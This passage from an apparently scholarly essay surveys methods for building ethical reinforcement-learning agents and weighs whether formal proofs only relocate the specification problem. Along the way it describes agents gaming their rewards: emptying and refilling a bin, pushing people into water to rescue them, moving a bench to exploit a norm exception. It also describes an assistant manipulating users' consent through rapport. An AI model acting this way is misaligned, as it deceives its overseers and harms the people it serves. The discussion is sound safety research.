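The model assumes that people prefer A 73% of the time if A has a total reward of 1 and B a total of 0, and 95% of the time if the totals are 3 and 0. This is the kind of assumption about rationality that Armstrong and Mindermann's result requires. In this model, people make mistakes at random rather than all making the same one.

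In one test of MORAL, six lost people stood on a small grid and the agent had 75 steps to escort them. Its task reward covered only the time it spent at a fire extinguisher. After 50 demonstrations of rescues and 25 comparisons, it saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. After 1,000 comparisons, a method that learns a single reward from comparisons alone saved 5.62 people and spent about 12 steps there. That method had neither the demonstrations nor the task reward, so the test favoured MORAL. The experts and the answers to the comparisons were simulated.

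In a larger world, one simulated expert helped people and another cleaned up dirt, but both avoided breaking vases. Peschl and colleagues then tried to corrupt the agent by always preferring the run that broke more vases, but the agent broke fewer as training went on. The weights on the learned rewards cannot be negative, so if both rewards discourage breaking vases, no mixture of them can encourage it. Peschl and colleagues caution that this protection works only if every learned reward leads to safe behaviour. By the same reasoning, if both rewards favour dropping litter, no set of preferences can teach the agent to use the bin.

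MORAL's theorem concerns the policy that maximises a mixture of the experts' learned rewards, plus a bonus for varied behaviour. For fixed weights, this policy has the smallest weighted average distance of any policy from the behaviour that the learned rewards predict for each expert. The guarantee is only relative to the experts, who may or may not behave ethically.

### Asking people what a value means

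Demonstrations mix up two things that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues separate in their paper on the value systems of societies. One is what a value such as safety means in practice, which they call its grounding. The other is how important the value is to a person. They assume that people largely agree on the grounding, as they think doctors do in medicine, but differ on importance. Their method has five steps:

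1. The designers name the values.
2. Each person compares pairs of recorded runs, once for each value ("Which run is safer?") and once overall.
3. Neural networks learn one reward per value, shared by the whole society, that reproduces the answers about that value.
4. The algorithm sorts people into groups and gives each group a set of weights for the values. It alternates between moving each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall answers and adjusting the weights and rewards.
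5. An agent learns a policy for each group. At regular intervals, the algorithm asks people to compare some of the agent's own recent runs, and it updates the rewards and groups.

The algorithm also has to decide how many groups to form. It tries to minimise

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

Representativeness is the average share of a person's overall comparisons that their group's weights predict correctly. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. Splitting people into more groups can raise representativeness, but if two groups are nearly identical, conciseness falls towards zero.

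Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this in two simulated worlds. In the first, firefighters put out a fire and rescue people, and they care about "professionalism" (following best practice) and "proximity" (saving lives above all else). This society has 15 simulated people with five sets of weights. The second world is the car that avoids pedestrians and bumps, with 28 simulated people and 14 sets of weights. The table shows how many comparisons the learned rewards predicted correctly among those set aside for testing, averaged over ten runs. The first column of results is for an earlier version of the method, which learns only from the recorded runs and skips the later questions.

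| What the rewards had to predict | Recorded runs only | With questions during training |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: professionalism | 86.0% | 96.7% |
| Firefighters: proximity | 85.8% | 95.1% |
| Firefighters: overall preference | 91.5% | 96.8% |
| Car: achievement | 77.5% | 88.6% |
| Car: safety | 68.2% | 88.3% |
| Car: comfort | 62.8% | 74.8% |
| Car: overall preference | 77.1% | 90.8% |

The rewards learned from recordings of firefighters look fairly accurate, but no policy trained on them scored above zero on both values, although good policies in this world score well above zero on both. This looks like a Goodhart effect, in which the rewards were right about runs similar to the recordings but the agent ended up in situations where they were wrong. Asking questions about the agent's own behaviour solved most of this problem. In the litter-and-bin loop, such questions would let residents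 watch the agent empty the bin and object to it.

In the firefighter test, fewer than half of the group weights found by the better version led to a policy exactly as good as the best available one. In the car test, it found four to six groups, although there were 14 sets of weights. The simulated people answered according to rewards that researchers had written by hand. The tests therefore show that the method can recover a specification from consistent answers, but real people's answers may not contain one.

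Learning from comparisons should reduce misweighting, since people judge whole runs instead of putting a number on each violation. It can also fill gaps within a value. If a designer forgets to penalise driving too close to a cyclist, people who see it will still rate the run as less safe. However, the designers still choose which values people are asked about. If they leave out privacy, it affects the agent only as far as it influences the overall comparisons.

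Assuming that people agree on what a value means can introduce a new omission. Suppose that two of the 28 people in the car's society are cyclists who are frightened when a car passes at the legal distance, and that the other 26 do not notice. A safety reward that ignores the cyclists still matches the views of 93% of the society about such cases, and the algorithm looks for the reward with the highest average agreement. A separate set of weights could preserve the cyclists' view only if they disagreed with the others about how much safety matters, but here they disagree about what counts as safe.

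### A proof about a learned reward

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do not prove that their agents behave ethically. Designers could try to prove this by applying the ethical embedding to the learned rewards. The theorem for ranked values would still apply, because it holds for any rewards in a finite model. However, it would guarantee ethical behaviour only as the learned rewards define it, and those rewards depend on the answers people gave, the model of how they answer, and what the networks learned from those answers.

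The embedding is poorly suited to learned rewards, though. A neural network is slightly wrong almost everywhere, so it could produce many false bonuses like the one for waiting that kept the learner in the street. The existence condition of the single-value theorem could also fail, because there may be no policy without violations if the network assigns a penalty of 0.003 to ordinary walking.

Designers could round every small number to zero, but someone would have to choose the threshold by hand. A threshold of 0.05 would remove the false bonus for waiting, along with any true praise worth less than 0.05.

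Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid the problem by using ordinary weights. If a group weights safety at 0.6 and achievement at 0.4, an error of 0.01 in safety is worth only 0.015 points of achievement. But then safety never has strict priority, so a large enough gain in achievement outweighs a collision, even if everyone in the group would say it should not.

### Agents that follow reasons

A master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, objects to any use of numbers to settle moral conflicts. It argues that rewards commit designers to consequentialism (the view that only the outcomes of acts matter morally) and hide the trade-offs between duties. For example, an agent might stop rescuing people when their chance of drowning at each step rises from 10% to 11%, although hardly anyone would see a moral difference between the two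 risks.

The thesis describes an agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It can push people off the bridge by bumping into them, and people sometimes fall into the water by accident. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It lists the morally relevant facts, such as "someone is in the water".
2. It applies the rules it has learned, which link facts to duties. Someone in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and someone on the bridge is a reason not to push.
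3. If no action fulfils all of these duties, it follows the rule with the higher priority. If it has not learned a priority, it chooses at random.
4. If the result includes a goal, such as a rescue, a neural network trained for that goal takes over. If it includes only prohibitions, the agent continues with its delivery, but a filter blocks actions that would probably violate them.

A "moral judge" corrects the agent by naming the duty it neglected and the reason for it. The agent adds this as a rule and ranks it above the rules it had just followed. The judge would eventually be a person or a group, but in the experiments it was a program with handwritten rules.

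This makes it easier to correct omissions, because the judge can add a norm without working out a number for it. But the agent still ignores the first person who falls into the water, and somebody has to notice the omission. The judge also can't add a norm about "someone is unconscious" if the designers never gave the agent a label for that fact.

The thesis includes a small proof that whenever a duty such as rescue takes control, the agent's next action also complies with every other duty it has accepted at that moment. Otherwise the two duties would conflict, and the agent would not have accepted both. So there is still a guarantee, relative to the rules that the judge has taught. But the guarantee also depends on defining fulfilment of the duty to rescue as taking whatever action the rescue network selects. By this definition, an agent would fulfil the duty even if a badly trained network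 made it walk in circles.

The networks learn from handwritten rewards, which can also be misspecified. The rescue network gets its reward only when nobody is left in the water. The thesis explains that with a reward for each rescue, the network would probably learn to push people in so that it could pull them out, as in the litter-and-bin loop, and the agent's reasons would still be flawless. The bridge network's reward has a milder fault. It penalises only actual pushing, so the agent steps onto a bridge that someone is crossing, although the judge considers this wrong. The judge's objections do not change the behaviour, because the agent already knows the rule and ignores feedback that repeats it. The thesis suggests learning these rewards from human feedback, which would bring back the difficulties of learned values.

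### A comparison on the bridge

The thesis also reports training an agent with the ethical embedding of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues and comparing it with the reason-based agent over 1,000 episodes each. The judge had taught the reason-based agent to prioritise rescuing over not pushing.

| Result | Ethical embedding | Reason-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with somebody in the water | 874 | 631 |
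| Successful rescues | 874 | 631 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 0 | 44 |
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The agent with the embedding did better than the reason-based agent. When someone on the bridge blocked its way, it waited one step and still reached the drowning person in time. It also learned where a person would fall in and went there beforehand. The reason-based agent often finished its delivery before anyone fell, and it pushed someone off the bridge in all 44 conflicts between its duties.

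The thesis attributes the better result to overfitting. The agent with the embedding had learned how long people stay afloat in this simulation and where they fall, which it could not know in a real city. This is a fair warning about states that designers did not foresee. When the dangerous spot was moved, that agent made only 61 rescues in 791 episodes with somebody in the water. The reason-based agent also did badly, with 99 rescues in 396 such episodes, but it had the advantage of needing only its rescue network retrained. The other agent needed a new ethical weight and complete retraining. On a nine-by-nine grid with three bridges, the program that computes the weight did not finish within two hours.

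A fixed priority also handles severity poorly. The thesis tested the reason-based agent in a version of the environment with chance events, where every episode started in the conflict and bumping into somebody pushed them off the bridge half the time. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent completed 761 of 1,000 rescues and pushed 456 people off the bridge. At 30%, it completed 413 rescues and pushed 450 people off. Its priorities did not change, because probabilities play no part in its reasoning. The thesis acknowledges this limitation and suggests that a judge who saw such results might revise the priority.

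One of its criticisms of ethical environments seems mistaken. It states that the method cannot be applied directly where chance affects what happens next, and that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested it only in deterministic settings. But their theorem covers any finite MDP that meets its conditions, and the civility game already involves chance.

### Arguments, exceptions and unwritten norms

Most norms have exceptions, and some exceptions have exceptions. The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* represents these exceptions as arguments. Each stakeholder, such as the user, the police or the manufacturer, has an artificial advisor that argues about whether a norm applies in the current situation. An argument can defeat a norm, and a further argument can reinstate it. For example, "the passenger is badly injured" might defeat the norm against speeding, and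 "an ambulance has already arrived" would reinstate it. The learning agent then trains under the advisors' supervision.

Basing verdicts on arguments reduces errors caused by overly simple norms, and people can inspect those arguments. Someone still has to supply the norms, but the thesis adds an algorithm that automatically extracts the arguments behind the advisors' decisions, though these can only be as good as the decisions themselves.

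Exceptions also give the agent a new way to exploit its instructions. A delivery robot that must not cross a lawn unless the path is blocked can push a bench onto the path and then cross without violating the norm. The thesis calls this norm avoidance, compares it to reward hacking and proposes a way to mitigate it. A perfect list of exceptions does not prevent norm avoidance, because the exception for a blocked path is reasonable. The thesis leaves formal guarantees to future work. A proof that the agent follows the advisors' verdicts would only show that it complies with their norms and arguments, and the robot with the bench could satisfy it.

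*HAVA* (2025) combines written and learned standards. Legal and safety norms are often available as explicit rules, but many social norms are unwritten, and a program has to learn them from data. HAVA tracks how well the agent complies with both kinds of norm and summarises this in a number called the agent's reputation. The agent's rewards are weighted by its reputation, so an agent that behaves badly gains less from doing its task.

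Combining written rules with learned standards addresses an objection to each. The rules can cover situations missing from the data, such as meeting an ambulance, while courtesies that nobody wrote down can be learned from the data. But the learned part can still contain bad habits, and the designers have to decide how much each kind of violation harms the agent's reputation. The loss of reputation may also be too small to prevent a violation. If a violation halves the agent's reputation but a forbidden shortcut triples its reward, the agent still gains by taking the shortcut. To prove that the agent never takes it, designers would have to show that no shortcut in the model gains enough to outweigh the lost reputation, and the proof would depend on both the rules and the data.

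### Habits instead of verdicts

*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* criticises both rules and rewards. It argues that rules work badly when a situation is ambiguous or changing, and that they do not create lasting habits. Rewards often combine different moral considerations into one number, which hides trade-offs and encourages agents to exploit the measure. The paper proposes treating ethics as character, meaning dispositions in an agent's policy that remain stable when incentives, partners or circumstances change.

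Its plan has several parts. Agents would learn from imperfect but mostly good examples set by others. Values would remain separate, with limits on the risk of harm, and designers would draw openly on several ethical traditions. The agent would also feel a pull towards a reference policy that represents virtuous behaviour and that people can update. In a simple version, it maximises

J(π) − λ × (distance between π and the reference policy)

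where λ is the strength of the pull.

Penalising departures from the reference policy should help against Goodhart effects. A good neighbour uses the bin once and goes to work, so an agent that repeatedly empties and refills it moves far from the reference policy and loses value at every step. Like a quantilizer, the penalty works even if nobody foresaw this loop. It helps less in unfamiliar states. If all the examples come from dry streets, for instance, the reference policy's action on an icy road may be arbitrary.

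The strength of the pull towards the reference policy, λ, has to be set correctly, as the ethical weight does. If skipping the bin in the civility game counts as one unit of distance from that policy, λ must exceed 7 for the agent to keep using the bin, the same threshold as for the ethical weight. With a lower λ, the agent skips the bin to gain more reward. A very high λ makes the agent copy its examples, including their faults.

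The paper sets out a research programme and proves no theorem about ethical behaviour. For a finite model, designers could probably prove that a strong enough pull towards the reference policy keeps the agent close to it. The guarantee would then be relative to the people who served as examples. The paper also proposes a different way to judge agents, which is to check whether their traits persist when conditions change. Such tests could reveal a fault that a proof about one model cannot, but someone has to choose which traits to test.

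### The alternatives compared

The table includes only the main assumption and the main new error for each approach.

| Approach | Source of the standard | Remaining assumption | Error reduced | Error introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations with questions | Experts' behaviour and one person's comparisons | The experts behave well, and their behaviour reflects their values | Omission of norms that people follow without stating them | Bad habits that all the experts share |
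| Values learned from comparisons | Many people's judgements about runs | The list of values is complete, and people agree on what each one means | Misweighting, and Goodhart effects if people see the agent's own runs | Small errors everywhere, and minority views lost in the average |
| Reasons taught by a judge | The judge's corrections | The judge reasons well, and the agent has labels for the relevant facts | Omission, once somebody has noticed it | Priorities that ignore probabilities, and flawed rewards inside the networks |
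| Arguments between advisors | Stakeholders' norms and exceptions | The norms and arguments are correct | Omission of exceptions | Norm avoidance |
| Written and learned norms with a reputation | Explicit rules and social data | The rules and data together cover what matters | Omission of unwritten norms | Violations that gain more than the lost reputation costs |
| Character | Examples of good behaviour | The examples are virtuous and relevant to new situations | Goodhart effects | Copied faults, or habits too weak to resist temptation |

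## Whether the framework solves the specification problem or relocates it

Designers can write an ethical standard, learn it from people or teach it as reasons, but any proof about the resulting agent holds only relative to that standard. Critics can therefore object that the proofs move the problem of specifying ethics into the standard itself, which the proofs take as given. This relocation thesis has a strong and a weak version.

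### The strong and the weak version

According to the strong version, the proofs leave the hard problem untouched:

1. The hard part of making an agent ethical is to state correctly what it ought to do.
2. The theorems start from a moral value, a set of norms and evaluations that somebody has already written.
3. Anyone who can write a correct moral value for an environment already knows what an agent ought to do there.
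4. So the theorems help only people who have already solved the hard problem.

Premise 3 is too strong. A person can state the rules of chess, including what counts as winning, without knowing how to play well. Similarly, the designers of the Public Civility Game can know that hitting people is forbidden and using the bin is praiseworthy without knowing that the ethical weight must exceed 7. At a weight of 6, their agent would use the bin on only about half of its journeys.

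The premise is partly true, though. In the litter-and-bin variant, the designers judged each act sensibly and still got an agent that emptied and refilled the bin forever. To check their reward, they would have had to find the policy it favoured and then judge that policy. The algorithm finds the policy for them, and bad behaviour is usually easier to recognise than to predict.

The weak version grants that the proofs achieve something:

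1. Designers need a written reward that agrees with the intended standard wherever a difference would change the best policy. They also need an agent that follows this reward when its task pulls the other way.
2. The theorems meet the second need in finite, fully known environments, if an ethical policy exists and the agent finds an optimal one.
3. The theorems provide no information about whether the written reward agrees with the intended standard.
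4. So the proofs turn one problem into two and solve one of them.

This version is hard to deny, but the two problems are less separate than it suggests, because solving the second changes how accurately the first has to be solved. Bonuses have to be specified more accurately than before, since the embedding magnifies even a tiny bonus given by mistake. Less accuracy is needed for penalties, since their size does not affect which policies count as ethical.

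### What the framework claims to solve

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues list "a solution to the reward specification problem" among the contributions of their 2022 paper. They formally define the problem as computing, from a given moral value and an MDP, a reward whose optimal policies are aligned with that value. The specification theorem solves this problem of translating a value into a reward wherever the existence condition holds. The formal problem is narrower than the one many readers would take the phrase to mean, which is how to get a reward to express what people want.

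Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues openly take the ethical objective as given, and their diagram of the process shows it as an outside input. They guarantee ethical behaviour if designers perform both steps "correctly". This can mean that the numbers match the moral value, which they prove, or that the moral value matches the intended standard, which they have to assume. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they write of tackling the whole value alignment problem. Yet in reviewing earlier work, they accept that purely "top-down" approaches, which write ethical knowledge directly into an agent, cannot deal with the whole problem.

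They also concede that their definition of ethical behaviour may seem too restrictive, and compare it to the assumption in game theory that rational agents always maximise their utility. The comparison is fair. Game theorists prove many theorems from that assumption, but don't treat them as evidence that people are rational.

The remaining work is easier to see in a later paper, *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir. It computes protocols for firefighters who care about professionalism and proximity, the same two values Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used. For each value, the designers write an alignment function, which gives every action in every state a number from −1 to 1. The researchers call it difficult to define a function that weighs the values against each other, so their algorithm returns 50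 protocols, none of which is beaten by another on both values. The people in charge then choose among them.

One of the handwritten functions seems to contain a mistake. The professionalism of evacuating people is

max(0, 1 − 0.2f − 0.1v)

where f stands for the intensity of the fire and v for visibility. According to the text, professionalism should fall as the fire grows and visibility gets worse. In the worked example, the fire is out and visibility is good, so one would expect a value of 1, but the paper gives 0.9. This may be a slip in the example. It may also mean that good visibility has the code 1 and poor visibility the code 0, in which case the formula penalises firefighters for being able to see. The paper's theorem is true either way, because it holds for any alignment function.

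### What the proofs gain

The framework's clearest gain is that its algorithm sets the ethical weight. Designers who set it by trial and error could easily stop at 6 by mistake, because the agent no longer hits anybody at that weight. The algorithm prevents this kind of error as long as its model is right. But it only balances ethics against the task, so it cannot correct a reward in which designers have rated two praiseworthy acts in the wrong order.

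The framework also makes moral assumptions easier to audit. A resident who knows nothing about reinforcement learning can read the rule "hitting people with garbage is forbidden" and ask why no rule mentions litter. They would learn little from a single reward of −3.7 that combines speed, cost and harm, and even less from the connections of a neural network.

A program can check some of the assumptions, including the existence condition and the agreement between norms and evaluations. It can also look for norms that no policy in the model could violate, which usually means someone mislabelled an action. It can also report how much individual value the agent gives up for ethical behaviour, so that people can discuss whether less litter is worth that loss.

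Finally, the proofs narrow the search for the cause when something goes wrong. If a certified agent harms somebody, investigators can set aside the possibility that the weight was too low for the model and concentrate on the written reward, the model of the environment, the learning method and the program code.

### What no computation inside the model can check

Imagine two streets without bins. Residents of the first do not mind litter, but those of the second think littering is wrong. The designers use the same model and written reward for both. The agent throws its garbage aside on both streets, which is wrong only on the second.

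A program that receives only the model and the reward has the same input in both cases, so it must return the same output. However much computing power it has, it cannot report an error on the second street without also reporting one on the first. A program that also received the residents' views could do better, and a language model might well produce a norm against litter, but both would be using evidence from outside the model and the reward.

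Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that a system satisfies its specification, from validation, which establishes that the specification expresses what people need. The theorems and the existence condition belong to verification. Only validation can detect the difference between the two streets.

### The moon over Greenland

Computer scientists encountered this distinction in program verification long before anyone wrote ethical rewards. In that field, someone writes a formal specification of what a program should do and then proves that the program satisfies it. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, warned a symposium on accidental nuclear war against trusting such proofs too far.

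Smith's main example is a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. The officers who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. Proving the program correct would not have prevented the alarm, since the program did what its designers had specified, and their model of the world did not include the moon.

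Suppose a specification says that, given a number C, a program must find A and B such that A × B = C. A program that always answers 1 and C satisfies this, and a programmer can prove it. If the specification then excludes 1, a program can still answer −1 and −14 when given 14. The designers of the litter-and-bin variant were in a similar position after forbidding one way of earning extra praise.

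Smith thought computer scientists should use the term "relative consistency" instead of "correctness" for such proofs, because the proofs show only that two formal descriptions agree. In the ethical theorems, "ethical" could similarly become "consistent with the listed norms and bonuses". That phrase sounds less impressive, but readers would be less likely to mistake it for a moral judgement.

Smith also saw benefits in proofs, because people who try to prove something about a program have to spell out their model and often discover errors on the way. But a proof cannot replace experience in the real setting, and neither can a simulation, because the simulation is built on the same model as the program. The civility agent trained in the model that the theorem assumes, so its success confirms that the algorithm works but provides no evidence about real streets.

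The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, quoted in a blog post by egdaylight, similarly writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

### Bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for errors in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each coordinates several servers so that they keep consistent data. The researchers found 16 bugs, distributed as follows:

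| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols, the rules by which servers coordinate | 0 | None |
| Unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server applied an old update again when the network delivered it twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A required property was missing |

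The 11 bugs in the connecting code arose because the proofs made false assumptions about the surroundings, for example that the network never loses or repeats a message. These bugs resemble errors in the model of an environment, such as the icy road missing from the simulated car's states.

The two specification bugs have close counterparts in ethical rewards. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out a repeated request only once, which is like omitting a norm. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the protection against repeats, and the program still passed verification. When told of the gap, the developers said they had known about it and did not consider the requirement part of the property they were proving. In Chapar, a test was supposed to check that a photo was available once a post had announced it. The test checked the post a second time instead,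 so it could never fail, just as an agent can never violate a norm against an action it cannot take.

These findings count against the strong relocation thesis, though the study acknowledges that three research prototypes are a small sample. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, although even mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. The remaining errors lay mostly in components of a few hundred lines, and the researchers built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16. The proofs had relocated the problem to a smaller area, where it was easier to deal with.

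The ethical proofs deal with less of the difficulty than proofs about distributed protocols do. Those protocols are hard to get right, but their specifications are often short enough for people to review. In ethics, the hard part is deciding what the reward should contain, and choosing a large enough weight is comparatively easy. The weak thesis is correct that the theorems solve one of these two problems, but it is the easier one of choosing the weight.

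### A proof with a stated scope

Smith's other worry was complexity. In 1985, programmers could verify programs of at most a few hundred lines, a limit that has since largely disappeared. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines. The model also found hundreds of errors that earlier testing had missed, which fits Smith's remark about the benefits of attempting a proof.

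The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, programs that feed a library large numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only some inputs, while a proof covers all of them up to a limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions:

- The proofs cover 239 specified entry points, the places where a test calls a library.
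- The inputs must be smaller than 64 megabytes.
- The program runs in a modelled environment, with a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.
- The guarantee is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code).

A library that turned every photograph into a black square could satisfy such a proof if no assertion ruled it out. This should not mislead anyone, because the guarantee covers only crashes, not the content of the pictures.

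An accurate statement of the civility theorem would be something like this: "In this model, an agent that finds an optimal policy never takes the action labelled 'hit' and earns as much praise as any policy could for the action labelled 'bin'." A resident reading this would see at once that it doesn't mention litter, whereas "The agent is guaranteed to behave ethically" hides that omission.

### Where the comparison with software fails

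Programmers can usually check a specification against something outside it. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a method of compressing data, conforms to RFC 1950, the published document that defines the format. Two programmers who disagree about what the program should produce can look it up there. Programmers can also recognise a crash without needing a theory of what a crash is.

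Researchers can grade program specifications automatically. In a 2026 evaluation summarised by ScienceToStartup, Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the programming problems, and 81.3% also passed an automatic scoring method. Some of the others may be good specifications that the scoring method missed. Civility, however, has no agreed reference for grading a specification. People who all value civility can disagree about whether it is acceptable to leave a bag beside a full bin for the cleaners to collect.

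The difference is one of degree, since people dispute software specifications too. IronFleet's developers and the researchers who examined it disagreed about what its specification should contain. Conversely, almost everyone agrees that one should not throw garbage at people, so designers can validate that norm about as confidently as a requirement not to crash. For a contested norm, they can at most establish that the reward matches a particular group's standard.

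That raises the question of whose standard counts, which Smith illustrates with a chain of instructions. People want peace, the president takes this to require a strong defence, the defence department wants nuclear weapons, and at the end a technician writes a program that distinguishes two volts from four. The program might be exactly what the technician's manager asked for and still not be what the people wanted. A norm about garbage can go through a similar chain, from residents to a city council to a contractor to a programmer. If each of them checks their work only against the previous instruction, nobody compares the reward with what the residents wanted.

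### The argument against fixed specifications

The weak thesis allows that somebody could, with enough care, write an ethical reward that is good enough. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, disputes this for advanced autonomous systems whose specification stays fixed. The argument, first posted in December 2025, has three premises:

- Facts about what people do or prefer cannot settle what they ought to do, as David Hume observed.
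- Some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure, so no single scale can represent them all. Spizzirri takes this from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin.
- A capable system changes the world, and this can change what the concepts in its specification mean.

Spizzirri illustrates the third premise with consent. Designers train an assistant to get its users' approval before it takes important steps. Over time, the assistant builds an emotional rapport with users, and they approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant still obtains consent in the sense the designers had in mind, but the word now covers both approval that users would have given anyway and approval that they give because of the rapport.

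Each problem has partial remedies, but Spizzirri argues that they undermine one another. More data about people's behaviour would help only if it reflected a coherent standard, which the second premise rules out. Designers can keep several objectives separate, but the agent has to follow one policy, so somebody must still weigh or rank the objectives. If the concepts then change, both remedies go out of date. Spizzirri traces the trouble to "closure", the moment when a specification stops changing in response to what it governs. A reward under the ethical theorems is closed in this sense, because the designers fix both the reward and the labels in the model before training.

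The first premise mainly affects standards learned from behaviour. Designers who write a norm by hand, such as "hitting people is wrong", assert it rather than derive it from data. They can be mistaken about the norm, but they have not confused "is" with "ought".

The second premise counts against fixed rankings of values, but it does not show that a fixed reward must lead to bad behaviour. If two options have no common measure, either may be acceptable. Spizzirri objects that a system that chooses arbitrarily can no longer claim to be aligned with people's values. But an open system would also have to choose, and Spizzirri accepts its choice if it fits the context and can be revised, since people manage no better. Designers of fixed rewards could fairly ask for some of the same leniency.

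The third premise is more convincing for a system that talks to millions of people than for a robot that carries garbage. Spizzirri accepts this and thinks fixed specifications are often adequate for "tool" systems, which have a limited task and outside monitoring. The small worlds in which researchers have tested the ethical theorems are close to this category.

Spizzirri's alternative is an "open specification", in which the system would form its values through continuing interaction with people and revise its concepts as well as its numbers. Regular retraining does not qualify, because each round produces another fixed target. Nobody has built such a system, and Spizzirri concedes that the strongest objection is that the term is a placeholder for a solution. The system's values could also drift or be manipulated, and whoever monitors the drift needs a standard, which may itself become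 fixed.

An open specification would also give up the guarantee, because there is no settled policy to certify if the standard never stops changing. Spizzirri does not claim to have proved that every fixed specification must fail, only that the known remedies fail together. For ethical rewards, the argument supports the more modest precaution of dating a certificate and stating when somebody will review the norms behind it.

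### Validating an ethical reward

Designers can begin validating an ethical reward by describing test situations, asking people how the agent should act, and comparing their answers with what the certified policy does. These people should not have seen the written reward or helped write it, because its authors would probably forget the same norms again.

Current practice falls well short of this. Vishwanath and colleagues found that researchers generally compare an ethical agent with agents that have no ethics, which it can easily outperform while still following a poor standard. They also warn against "anecdotal ethics", methods built around their developers' own moral sensitivities.

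Passing a test also provides only a limited guarantee. If a policy passes 300 situations chosen at random, designers can be 95% confident that it fails in no more than about 1% of such situations. An agent that meets 1,000 situations a day could still go wrong ten times a day. To lower that limit to one failure in 100,000, designers would need the policy to pass about 300,000 cases, and someone would have to judge each one.

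Designers can save effort by checking the parts of a reward that are likely to be wrong. Fonseca and colleagues recommend negative testing, in which a tool changes conditions, blocks updates or deletes statements in a program to see whether verification still succeeds. If the damaged program passes, the specification may be missing something, as IronFleet's was.

The same idea works for ethical rewards. A program takes the certified policy, changes its action in one state at a time and calculates the ethical value of each altered policy. With 1,000 states and five actions in each, there are 4,000 changes. People then look only at the altered policies that lose no ethical value. On a street without a bin, these could include one that makes the agent drop garbage just in front of its neighbour, which any resident would object to. Nobody has to think of tripping in advance, as long as the neighbour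 can trip in the model.

A second technique from the same study is to prove further properties of the specification. For example, designers could check whether every ethical policy leaves the street clean. If they had forgotten to include praise for using the bin, they would find that some ethical policies do not.

An independent review can estimate how many norms are missing by having two teams list norms without consulting each other. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the size of an animal population from two catches. If one team lists 20 norms and the other 18, with 15 on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 15 = 24. The teams have listed 23 between them, so about one is probably still missing. This assumes that the teams overlook norms independently. Two teams of young engineers who all drive to work may both forget what cyclists need, and more norms will then be missing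 than estimated.

Reviewers need to see behaviour as well as scores. In the firefighter paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have the decision-maker choose among the 50 protocols strictly by their alignment with the two values. The protocol chosen in the example scores 0.74 for proximity, the highest of the 50, and 0.48 for professionalism. Its first step is to evacuate people, although the equipment isn't ready and visibility is poor. Under the simulation's rules, this injures the firefighter. Neither alignment function directly penalises an injury unless it leaves the firefighter unable to continue. An experienced fire officer who watched the protocol would probably notice the injury, but could not learn of it from the two scores.

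The last stage is revision after use. Smith points out that people usually accept a program because it has worked reliably in its real setting for some time, and they expect some failures along the way. An ethical agent should therefore start where failures do little harm. A robot can first handle litter on a quiet street, under supervision, before it works in a crowd.

Each justified complaint can then become a test case, which the designers rerun after every later change because a new norm can have unexpected effects. In the litter-and-bin variant, a norm against taking garbage out of the bin left no policy that counted as ethical.

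Some test cases will have no agreed answer. If 60 of 100 residents object to a bag left beside a full bin, the designers have to decide whose view the agent will follow. Vishwanath and colleagues urge researchers to state the ethical assumptions in their systems, since others who build on the work may otherwise pass them on without realizing it. Recording the vote and who made the decision would let the residents reopen the question later. People can't complain about harms they don't notice, so someone also has to inspect samples of the agent's ordinary work.
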